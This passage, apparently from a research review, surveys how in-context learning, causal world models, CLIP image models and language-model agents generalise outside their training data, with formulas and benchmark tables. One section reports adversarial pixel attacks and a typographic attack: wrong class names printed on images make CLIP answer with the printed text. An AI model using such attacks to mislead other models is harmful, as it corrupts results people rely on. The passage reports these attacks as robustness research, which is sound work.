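However, the general method may not last. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) studied artificial documents, each made of words drawn at random from one of $D$ topics, where a topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ words. One way to predict the next word is to learn all the topics and work out which one the document uses. A more general way, which works for any topic, including new ones, is to add one to the word's count so far and divide by the number of words so far plus $K$. For example, if the vocabulary has four words and "red" has appeared three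 times in the first six, this rule gives "red" a probability of (3 + 1) / (6 + 4) = 0.4.

Cagnetta and Christensen calculated that, if there are enough topics, a model learns the counting rule first and switches to the memorised topics once the number of training tokens passes roughly $D \times K$, or about 16,000 for 512 topics and 32 words. Small transformers behaved as predicted, and their performance on new topics worsened after the switch. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that this decline is inevitable as data grow, unless limits on the model's size or training keep it from specialising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold, even when they trained their smaller models four times as long. Perhaps those models were too small, or their training still too short, for memorisation to replace the counting rule.

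### How much of the task space?

Thousands of training tasks may still be very similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore varied how much the tasks differed. Each task's rule was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the models trained only on rules within a chosen angle of a "pole". An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

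Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Models trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy outputs, the threshold rose to about 135°. The best predictor for rules inside the cap would never use a rule outside it, so these models also benefited from not fitting their training distribution perfectly.

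By then, the cap covered most of the sphere. A 120° cap covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary sphere and about 94% in ten dimensions. But Goddard and colleagues found the transition near the same angle in three dimensions as in ten, so the share of the surface covered does not seem to determine when it happens. They also trained 480 models, varying the number of rules as well as their spread. Some models handled new rules only within the cap, and others handled no new rules. To handle new rules outside the cap, a model needed to be trained on enough rules with a wide enough spread.

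Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a theoretical limit on which new rules a model can handle. Suppose some training rules depend only on a house's floor area and others only on its age. They proved that a simplified transformer trained on these rules can also handle rules that combine area and age, although it never saw one. It can't handle a rule that depends on the distance to a station, and its error grows as a rule depends more on that distance. Experiments with a small GPT-2-style model showed the same pattern.

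Kwon and colleagues propose that results like Goddard's occur because the apparently new tasks were combinations of old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on narrow caps of the sphere failed outside them, although even a narrow cap contains rules that can be combined to make any other rule. Having all the components in the training data seems to be necessary, but it isn't enough.

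### From regression to language

The regression experiments show that next-item prediction can produce a general method that nobody programmed and that works on tasks outside the training set. They also show that the variety of the data matters separately from the amount. Below the threshold, more data of the same kind made in-context learning of new tasks worse. Encouragingly, when Raventós and colleagues made the tasks harder by raising the number of inputs from 8 to 32, the threshold only rose from about 2^14 to 2^16, although the space of possible rules grew exponentially.

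We don't know of an equivalent threshold for language. Raventós and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to divide a text corpus into tasks, so we can't say whether GPT-3's training data contained thousands of tasks or billions, or how different they were. We therefore can't tell which side of a threshold a language model is on, or whether it would later show the decline that Cagnetta and Christensen describe.

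The regression task was also easier than language modelling. Every training sequence was a row of examples of one task, the same format as the test, whereas little web text is laid out that way. Every "new" task was also another linear rule, so in a sense the researchers did ask for the skill of fitting linear rules, and only the particular numbers were new. Translation and debugging, which a language model may have to switch between, differ much more than two linear rules do. Goddard and colleagues got similar transitions with some nonlinear rules, but they also cite studies in which transformers failed when the type of rule or the distribution of inputs changed. For language, Kwon and colleagues cite a study in which in-context learning generally succeeded only on data like the training data.

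None of this shows that the resulting skills are reliable. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some training distributions of regression problems, a transformer with many layers can make no errors on that distribution and still make large ones after a tiny shift, and that the shift needed becomes exponentially smaller as layers are added. Transformers that reuse the same parameters in every layer can avoid this problem under mild conditions. Two models with equally low prediction loss in training can therefore differ greatly on new inputs, and we can't tell from that loss which is more robust. These experiments also don't test whether a model pursues the intended goal, because fitting a line gives it no opportunity to pursue a wrong one.

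### What robustness requires

Other researchers start from robust behaviour and ask what a system must have learned to show it. Suppose a hospital's records cover 100 patients, of whom 30 have an infection, and the same 30 have a fever. A model can predict infection from fever perfectly in these records, which would look the same whether infection causes fever or fever somehow causes infection. The difference matters once the hospital gives every patient a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, 30 patients are still infected, and a model that relies on temperature will miss them all. If fever causes infection, removing the fever would have helped those patients.

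A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and so what happens when someone changes one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure adaptation by regret, the difference between the result the agent can expect and the best achievable. If regret is zero, one can work out the causal model of everything that affects the agent's success from its choices, except in some finely tuned environments. If regret is small, the model worked out this way is approximate. Its error grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

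The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient is infected, and we tell it that with probability $q$ someone has deliberately infected the patient. Otherwise the patient has the ordinary chance $p$ of infection. The agent should bet on infection once $q + (1-q)p$ exceeds one half. If it switches at $q = 2/7$, then $p$ must be 0.3. With enough bets of this kind, about enough variables, we can recover the whole network of causes.

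The result applies only to agents that can cope with shifts to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer shifts requires less causal knowledge. The proof is also limited to decisions that don't affect the outcome by changing the environment, so it applies to prediction and classification but not to steering a robot.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, deal with agents whose actions do change their surroundings. Their agent pursues many different goals, each a sequence of up to $n$ steps, in one unchanging environment that it can observe completely. It succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then reveal the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

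$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a 50% chance and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n$ is 51 and about 0.03 when $n$ is 501. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model. The researchers also trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and recovered fairly accurate models from them, even though each agent failed completely at some goals.

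This knowledge is weaker than what the 2024 theorem requires. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it may need to know this once the environment changes. They also caution that the presence of the model as information in the agent's behaviour does not prove that the agent plans with it.

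*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the result to agents that do well only on average, act partly at random, or see only part of their surroundings. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings must keep some memory of what it has seen, though its behaviour need not reveal the full workings of the environment. Nayebi also shows that an agent need not have learned distinctions that its goals never test. An agent could therefore excel at a narrow set of tasks and know very little about the rest of its environment.

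### Can passive data supply a causal model?

The theorems establish what a robust agent must have learned, but not whether any training method will teach it. Broad training creates an incentive to learn causes because a causal model helps with many tasks. But Richens and Everitt note that this incentive is useless if the training data are compatible with several causal models. No amount of computing power can determine the direction of cause from the hospital's original records alone. Robots trained by imitation face a similar problem when they try to infer what prompted a demonstrator's action.

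Predictive training can at least give a system a model of states it doesn't observe directly. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a GPT model, trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

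What a model can learn also depends on how its data was collected. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a self-supervised method that learns compact numerical descriptions of observations. In a simulated arm-reaching task, the method recovered the arm's true state when trained on random movements, but not when trained on goal-directed movements, which covered too few positions. Even with random movements, the effects of actions had to be learned separately.

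Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a passive learner can learn how to discover causes, even though it may be unable to learn every cause from its data. They built systems of five variables with random causal links and recorded an expert changing each variable in turn, then using the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. An agent learned to imitate these recordings without acting during training.

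The agent trained on systems in which variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, and was then tested on systems in which D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than those of simple rules such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value or following correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, of which five mattered, the agent also experimented correctly on combinations of variables it had never seen tested together.

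The agent learned passively, but from data that showed someone intervening and what happened next. It also had to be able to intervene during the test. Its success depended on how varied the causal systems in its training data were, much as in the regression experiments. In a more complex visual task, written explanations also helped, and allowed agents to generalise even when two possible causes had always occurred together in training.

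Internet text meets some of these conditions. It includes laboratory reports, repair guides and accounts of failed experiments, often with explanations. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. It could apply the strategy to new causal systems when its prompt included a few example experiments with the reasoning explained. This is evidence that pretraining alone can support causal experimentation, although the examples had already shown the model that its task was to experiment.

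## Where does the robustness of pretrained image models come from?

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned images. According to Wortsman and colleagues, it was the first model to show large effective robustness on a set of natural shifts where earlier methods had brought little or no gain. Other researchers then tried to identify which part of its training was responsible.

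CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, and the other turns a caption $s$ into a list $h(s)$ of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for how well the two match. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task, which was to pick out an image's own caption from 32,768 randomly sampled ones. The loss for image $i$ is

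$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\,g(x_i)\cdot h(s_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,g(x_i)\cdot h(s_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. Suppose there are only three captions, with scaled scores of 3 for the right one and 1 and 0 for the others. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If training raises its score to 5, the loss falls to 0.02.

To sort photographs into cats and dogs, a user writes the captions "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one with the higher score for each photograph. This is called zero-shot classification, although the model had already seen cats and dogs in training.

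CLIP's best version matched the ImageNet score of ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels. The table compares the CLIP scores that Wortsman and colleagues list with the ResNet-101 scores in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*.

| Test | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ordinary photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
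| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, same procedure | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | objects at odd angles | 32.6% | 70.0% | +37.4 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, sculptures and so on | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 2.7% | 77.2% | +74.5 |

OpenAI reported that CLIP closed up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. Some of the differences in the table overstate CLIP's robustness, though. ImageNet-A consists of images that a shallower version of ResNet-101 misclassified, so ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on it. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

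The two models in the table also have different designs. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* compares networks of the same design, one trained as CLIP and the other on ImageNet labels. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 was less accurate by 16 points on ImageNet and 10 points on ImageNetV2, but 25 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. With ViT-B/32, a small transformer, CLIP was well ahead on art and sketches, level on ObjectNet and slightly behind on ImageNet-A. CLIP's lead in plain accuracy is therefore most dependable for drawings and artworks, which are common on the web and rare in ImageNet.

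A test on handwritten digits also suggests that the coverage of the pretraining data matters. CLIP learned to read text in images fairly well, but it recognised only 88% of the digits in MNIST, a standard dataset on which people score 99.75%. OpenAI gave this as an example of CLIP's poor generalisation to images that its pretraining data did not cover.

### Captions, or images alone?

Captions are a form of supervision, because they often name the object in the picture. CLIP's success therefore doesn't show what a model could learn from images alone.

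Methods that use only images need another source of targets. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture and trains a network to give them similar codes, while giving different pictures different codes. Meta's DINO models, which reached their third version in 2025, also learn from unlabelled images. These networks don't learn category names, so someone has to add a classifier and train it on labels before the network can label a picture "dog".

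*How Robust Are Pre-Trained Models to Distribution Shift?* (2022) reports that self-supervised image models were consistently more robust than both networks trained on labels and autoencoders, which learn to compress an image and reconstruct it. Autoencoders also take their targets from the data, so the choice of self-supervised objective seems to matter. However, the researchers trained the final classifying layer on shifted data, to keep it from picking up misleading patterns in the ordinary data. The result therefore shows that the networks had extracted useful information, but not that an ordinary classifier built on them would use it.

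### The search for the cause

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used to classify images, and the contrastive loss used to match images with captions.

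They ruled out the number of images as the explanation because Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that more data from the same source raises accuracy but not effective robustness.

To test whether training on captions makes models more robust, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. One photograph of a payphone was titled "A Phone Call at Night". They trained one set of models to match the photographs with their captions and another to predict the photographs' class labels. Accuracy on shifted images followed roughly the same linear trend with ordinary accuracy in both sets, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from CLIP's text network, which had already been trained on captions for 400 million images, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

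They then tried more than a hundred wordings for the captions used to classify images, including class names surrounded by random words. Some increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. As for the loss, SimCLR's successor and other image-only methods with related objectives showed little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.

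The remaining possible explanation was the kind of images used for training. Fang and colleagues took a SimCLR network trained on the images, but not the captions, in YFCC-15M, a dataset of captioned Flickr photographs. They labelled 11% of the images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, then fine-tuned the network on those images. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of models trained on ImageNet.

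The comparison between collections is the most informative evidence here, because closely related image-only methods produced effective robustness when trained on Flickr photographs but almost none when trained on ImageNet. This fits Shi and colleagues' later finding that most of the advantage disappears once the reference tests represent both kinds of training data. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on varied pictures without paying anyone to label them.

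The labels in this experiment came from captions, however, and both models were only about half as accurate on ImageNet as OpenAI's best CLIP. Recent image-only models such as DINOv3 learn from far more pictures, and repeating the comparison at that scale would be a stronger test.

### What kind of variety?

"The training distribution" is a broad answer, because image collections differ in many ways. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied one of these, the mixture of visual styles. They trained CLIP models on photographs plus chosen combinations of clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles, keeping the amount of data about the same. They then tested the models on sketches of certain classes. Every model's training data included photographs of those classes.

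| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes not among the answers | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes not among the answers | 36.9% |
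| Four other styles, and sketches that included the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on clipart, paintings and the other styles raised accuracy on sketches by more than 10 points, although the model had not trained on sketches from DomainNet, the source of the test images. Surprisingly, training on sketches of only some of the test classes slightly lowered accuracy. A model that has seen sketches of cats but not dogs may learn that every sketch shows a cat or another class it has seen sketched. Kempf and colleagues tested this explanation by training on sketches of classes outside the test, and accuracy rose by 8 to 9 points.

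Even the best of these mixtures fell 7 points short of training on sketches of the tested classes. The method failed almost completely for doodles. With the other styles and some doodles in training, the model recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes it had seen in that style, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Removing the style's name, "quickdraw", from the captions didn't help. The internal units that contributed most to the model's answers overlapped less between doodles and other styles than among the other styles. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to process doodles separately, so what it had learned from photographs of dogs helped it little in recognising a doodle of a dog.

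Kempf and colleagues also qualify the conclusion about captions. Classifiers trained on class labels became more robust as the styles became more varied, but CLIP models were still more robust. The researchers suggest that richer captions may be the reason. Fang and colleagues had found no such benefit when they compared captions with labels, but they used ImageNet photographs, where a benefit that appears only with varied styles would not have shown up. Kempf and colleagues used roughly half a million to 10 million images, so whether their findings hold at the scale of OpenAI's CLIP remains open.

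### Adapting the model to one task

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model for one task. OpenAI tried a mild version of this by fitting only a new final layer to ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points but did not improve average accuracy on seven shifted tests. OpenAI compared training on a benchmark to preparing for an exam by studying only the questions from past exams.

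Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned all of CLIP's parameters, which reduced its robustness more. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on the five shifted tests fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The fine-tuned model improved on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, and got worse on the other four tests.

Their remedy, called WiSE-FT, is to average the parameters of the original model, $\theta_0$, and the fine-tuned one, $\theta_1$:

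$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

If a parameter was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, $\alpha = 0.5$ sets it to 0.4. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original.

| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | Averaged ($\alpha = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
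| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on every test. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points typically gives something no better than an untrained network. Here the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. The two models also make different mistakes. In a simpler version of the method that changes only the final layer, the original model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so each tends to determine the combined prediction where it is more accurate. Wortsman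 and colleagues leave open why averaging all the layers works so well.

WiSE-FT helped on other shifts too. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised scores under shifted conditions by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs, and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by at most 0.3 points.

In the same experiments, models fine-tuned with two different learning rates, which set how large each adjustment is, had ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other. But their accuracies on shifted data differed by up to 8 points. A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy could not have told which model was more robust.

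### Altered images and printed words

The tests so far used natural images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* also includes noise, blur, artificial restyling and adversarial attacks. On these, CLIP models did 11.8% worse on average than label-trained networks of the same design.

Part of the difference comes from CLIP's lower starting accuracy, and the researchers describe its effective robustness here as comparable. But some attacks did hurt CLIP more. One attack, which uses only the model's outputs to search for a damaging change to the pixels, cut the accuracy of the label-trained ResNet-50 from about 76% to 58%, and that of the CLIP version from about 60% to 31%, with changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Attacks prepared on a different network gave more mixed results, and the CLIP version of ResNet-101 did slightly better than its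 label-trained counterpart. When attackers had full access to a network and could refine their changes repeatedly, both kinds of ResNet scored close to zero.

CLIP's training on captions also created a weakness. The researchers printed the name of a wrong class in several places on each ImageNet picture. The CLIP version of ResNet-50 answered with the printed class for 40% of the pictures, compared with 0.03% for the label-trained version. OpenAI had presented CLIP's ability to read as an exciting capability that standard ImageNet models lack. Reading was not a specified goal of the training, and neither was knowing when to ignore text.

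The researchers also suspected that overlap with the training data partly explained CLIP's success on natural shifts. When they removed test images that had matches in part of that data, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on a set of artificially restyled images. This fits their suspicion, but images with close matches on the web may also be more typical, and so easier for any model.

### New conditions and biased examples

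*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) suggests a rule for when pretraining helps a fine-tuned model. It distinguishes two reasons why models fail under distribution shift and illustrates them with a classifier for cats and dogs.

In the first case, every photograph in the fine-tuning data was taken by day, so the model has to extrapolate to classify photographs taken at night. Pretraining can help because the model may already have learned features that don't depend on the lighting.

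In the second case, 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. The model learns to use the background as a clue, which nobody intended, because it gives the right answer for most of these photographs. The model then fails when most of the cats are outdoors, even though the fine-tuning data included some outdoor cats. Pretraining does little to prevent the model from learning this rule.

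Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features. Suppose one feature measures darkness and another measures whether the scene is indoors. In the daytime photographs darkness is always zero, so it never contributes to the loss, and training never changes its weight. The weight stays where pretraining left it. The indoor feature does vary, so the fine-tuning data determine its weight, whatever value it started with. In general, the final weights are

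$$\hat w = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \operatorname{proj}_{W_{\text{ref}}^{\perp}} w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second is the part of the initial weights $w_{\text{init}}$ in directions absent from those data, and pretraining can make a difference only through this term.

The idea might not carry over from logistic regression to large networks, so the researchers tested it on altered versions of ImageNet. In two versions, the shifted images contained nothing new. One removed a link between colour tint and class that had held in training, and the other changed how often each class appeared. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to either shift. They had a clear advantage when the shifted images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from training.

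The rule may also help explain CLIP's uneven results. Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined 55 pretrained models that developers had fine-tuned on ImageNet, the largest of which had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image–text pairs. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none had more than 1.8 points of it on ImageNetV2. Sketches look unlike ImageNet's photographs, whereas ImageNetV2's images look much like them and may just be harder examples. If so, a larger model or more pretraining data may raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 without adding effective robustness.

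The rule has exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite research on language models finding that pretraining can help with misleading correlations, because pretrained models learn more from the few examples that break the pattern, such as the outdoor cats. The rule also covers only biases in the fine-tuning data. A model used without fine-tuning avoids those biases, but it may still have picked up misleading correlations from the web.

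The two failures have different causes, so developers can treat them separately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took pretraining and a method that retrains the final layer on data balanced across regions, and tested them separately and together on satellite images from later years. Each helped by itself, mostly on different images, and the combination helped more.

Their most practical experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women and only 2% of the men are blond. A model can therefore use gender as a clue to hair colour, and then tends to misclassify blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on the whole collection gave little effective robustness. The researchers then fine-tuned it on just 64 pictures, made up of portraits of women and copies in which they had changed only the hair colour. This gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the set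 contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such edited pairs also avoided the bias, but needed many more pictures to reach comparable accuracy.

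## How do language models behave in contexts their training did not cover?

A language model trained on much of the web rarely encounters an entirely new subject, so researchers test it with narrower changes, such as a different source of text, different numbers in a problem or different wording in a request. Some of these tests used base models, but most recent ones used chatbots and agents that developers had also trained on chosen examples and rewards.

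### Question answering on 15 other datasets

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models, the largest with 175 billion parameters. They built the models from pretrained networks such as GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, BERT and T5. Their reference test was SQuAD, in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. The 15 other datasets drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, film plots, medical articles and English exams from China.

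They scored answers by F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that belong in the answer, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "Marie Curie in Paris", precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. People score about 95 out of 100 on SQuAD.

The researchers fine-tuned some models on SQuAD's training questions. They prompted others with only the passage and the question (zero-shot), or with a few worked examples as well (in-context learning). The prompted models had no training after pretraining, so their results are evidence about base models.

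Almost every model did worse on the other datasets than on SQuAD. Among fully fine-tuned models, a model's SQuAD score largely predicted its scores on the other datasets. Changing the architecture, model size or fine-tuning method made no noticeable difference to robustness, and neither did two methods designed to improve it. The zero-shot and in-context models had higher effective robustness, meaning that they did much better on the other datasets than the fine-tuned models' trend would predict from their SQuAD scores.

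But they did not have higher scores. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher than the best in-context model on SQuAD and about the same on the other datasets.

When Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, effective robustness fell. Fine-tuning for this kind of task usually adds a new output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage. With few examples, models stayed more robust if they kept their original output layer and learned to write the answer out. Awadalla and colleagues think keeping the original layer preserves some of the robustness of zero-shot use, much as averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned version did for images.

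Two cautions from the image research apply here. The datasets differed from SQuAD's training questions, but the pretraining data may well have contained similar reviews and news articles. SQuAD is also a less natural reference test for a model that never trained on it, and Shi and colleagues showed with images that using such a reference test can inflate effective robustness.

### The same problem with a different surface

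In 2024 researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test made from 100 school mathematics problems. They turned each problem into a template, so that a program could replace the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. A further version added a detail that had no bearing on the answer. An invented problem of the same type shows the changes:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
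| Original | Maya picks 12 apples on Monday and 15 on Tuesday. On Wednesday she picks twice as many as on Monday. How many apples does she have? | 51 |
| New name and numbers | Tomas picks 37 pears on Monday and 46 on Tuesday. On Wednesday he picks twice as many as on Monday. How many pears does he have? | 157 |
| Irrelevant detail | The same as the second version, except that five of Wednesday's pears are a bit smaller than usual. | 157 |

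Researchers tested base and post-trained models on altered arithmetic word problems. Changing the names had little effect on accuracy, changing the numbers lowered it more, and adding irrelevant details lowered it by up to 65%. For example, a model might subtract five pears from the total because they are small, and answer 152 instead of 157. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, handled new numbers well, but its accuracy still fell by about 17 points when the problems contained irrelevant details.

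The drop in accuracy when a problem's numbers are changed could have several causes, including memorisation of the original problem and harder arithmetic in the new one. The errors that appear when irrelevant details are added are more revealing. In most school problems every number matters, so a model that has learned to use all of them will usually be right, but it will fail when a problem includes a number that doesn't matter.

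*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 paper by McCoy and colleagues, used the pretraining objective to predict where language models would make errors. It argued that a model trained to predict text should do better on tasks that are common in text, and when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already post-trained. In one task, GPT-4 had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and it was right 33% of the time. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it got none right.

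The researchers also asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, even though the procedure was the same.

Probability theory explains why a good predictor might make this mistake. Suppose the letters of a coded message favour "the boat left the part" over "the boat left the port" by 20 to 1, but "port" is 100 times more common in that position in ordinary text. A predictor that combines these odds will favour "port" by 5 to 1. This is sensible when reading a smudged note, where an odd word is probably a misreading, but wrong when decoding a cipher that specifies every letter exactly.

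McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1 in 2024. It did much better than the earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable as text. Reward training had therefore reduced the effect but not removed it. Although these results come from post-trained models, they are unusually informative about pretraining because the errors followed text frequencies, as the researchers had predicted from next-word prediction. Correct answers are harder to interpret, since any stage of training could have produced them.

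Current models can do much more than school arithmetic, and newer tests change more than the surface details of a problem. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, and the model must work out both the rules and the goal. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI software that kept the model's hidden reasoning available from one call to the next.

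Both runs used the same model, so much of its competence had not shown under the standard conditions. Learning a game requires remembering what earlier moves revealed, and a model that loses its reasoning between calls has to reconstruct it. GPT-6 Astra is heavily post-trained, so its score does not show how much of this ability came from pretraining.

### Twelve measures of reliability

A model that can learn an unfamiliar game may still give different results when someone repeats or rewords a request. Rabanser and colleagues measured this on two benchmarks, using 15 post-trained models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require browsing the web, using files and doing calculations. The second was the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer and can change bookings or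 issue refunds. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded each task five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data and tools. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task, and used GPT-4o to check the records for broken rules. From all this they calculated twelve metrics:

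| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way | low for all models |
| Consistency | Action types | whether attempts use the same mix of actions | fairly high |
| Consistency | Action order | whether the actions come in the same order | clearly lower than for action types |
| Consistency | Resources | how steady cost, time and tool use are | poor, especially on GAIA |
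| Robustness | Faults | accuracy kept when tools fail | high for most models |
| Robustness | Environment | accuracy kept when formats change | high for most models |
| Robustness | Prompt | accuracy kept when the request is reworded | varies widely |
| Predictability | Calibration | whether stated confidence matches the success rate | better in recent models |
| Predictability | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right | better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
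| Predictability | Brier score | overall accuracy of the stated confidence | better mainly on τ-bench |
| Safety | Compliance | share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | best in the newest models |
| Safety | Harm severity | how mild the violations were | mostly low or moderate harm |

Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed.

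Suppose an agent approves the same valid refund request on three attempts out of five. Its score for that task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. An agent that always approves the request, or always refuses it, scores 1. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore have very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the rest scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it. One that succeeds three times out of five on every task scores 0.04.

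For calibration, the researchers sort tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. They compare the average confidence $\bar c_b$ in each group with the actual success rate $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tasks in the group and $N$ is the total number of tasks. For example, an agent might review 100 pieces of code. On 60 it states 90% confidence and is right 55% of the time, and on the other 40 it states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.35 and 0, so its calibration is 1 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.79.

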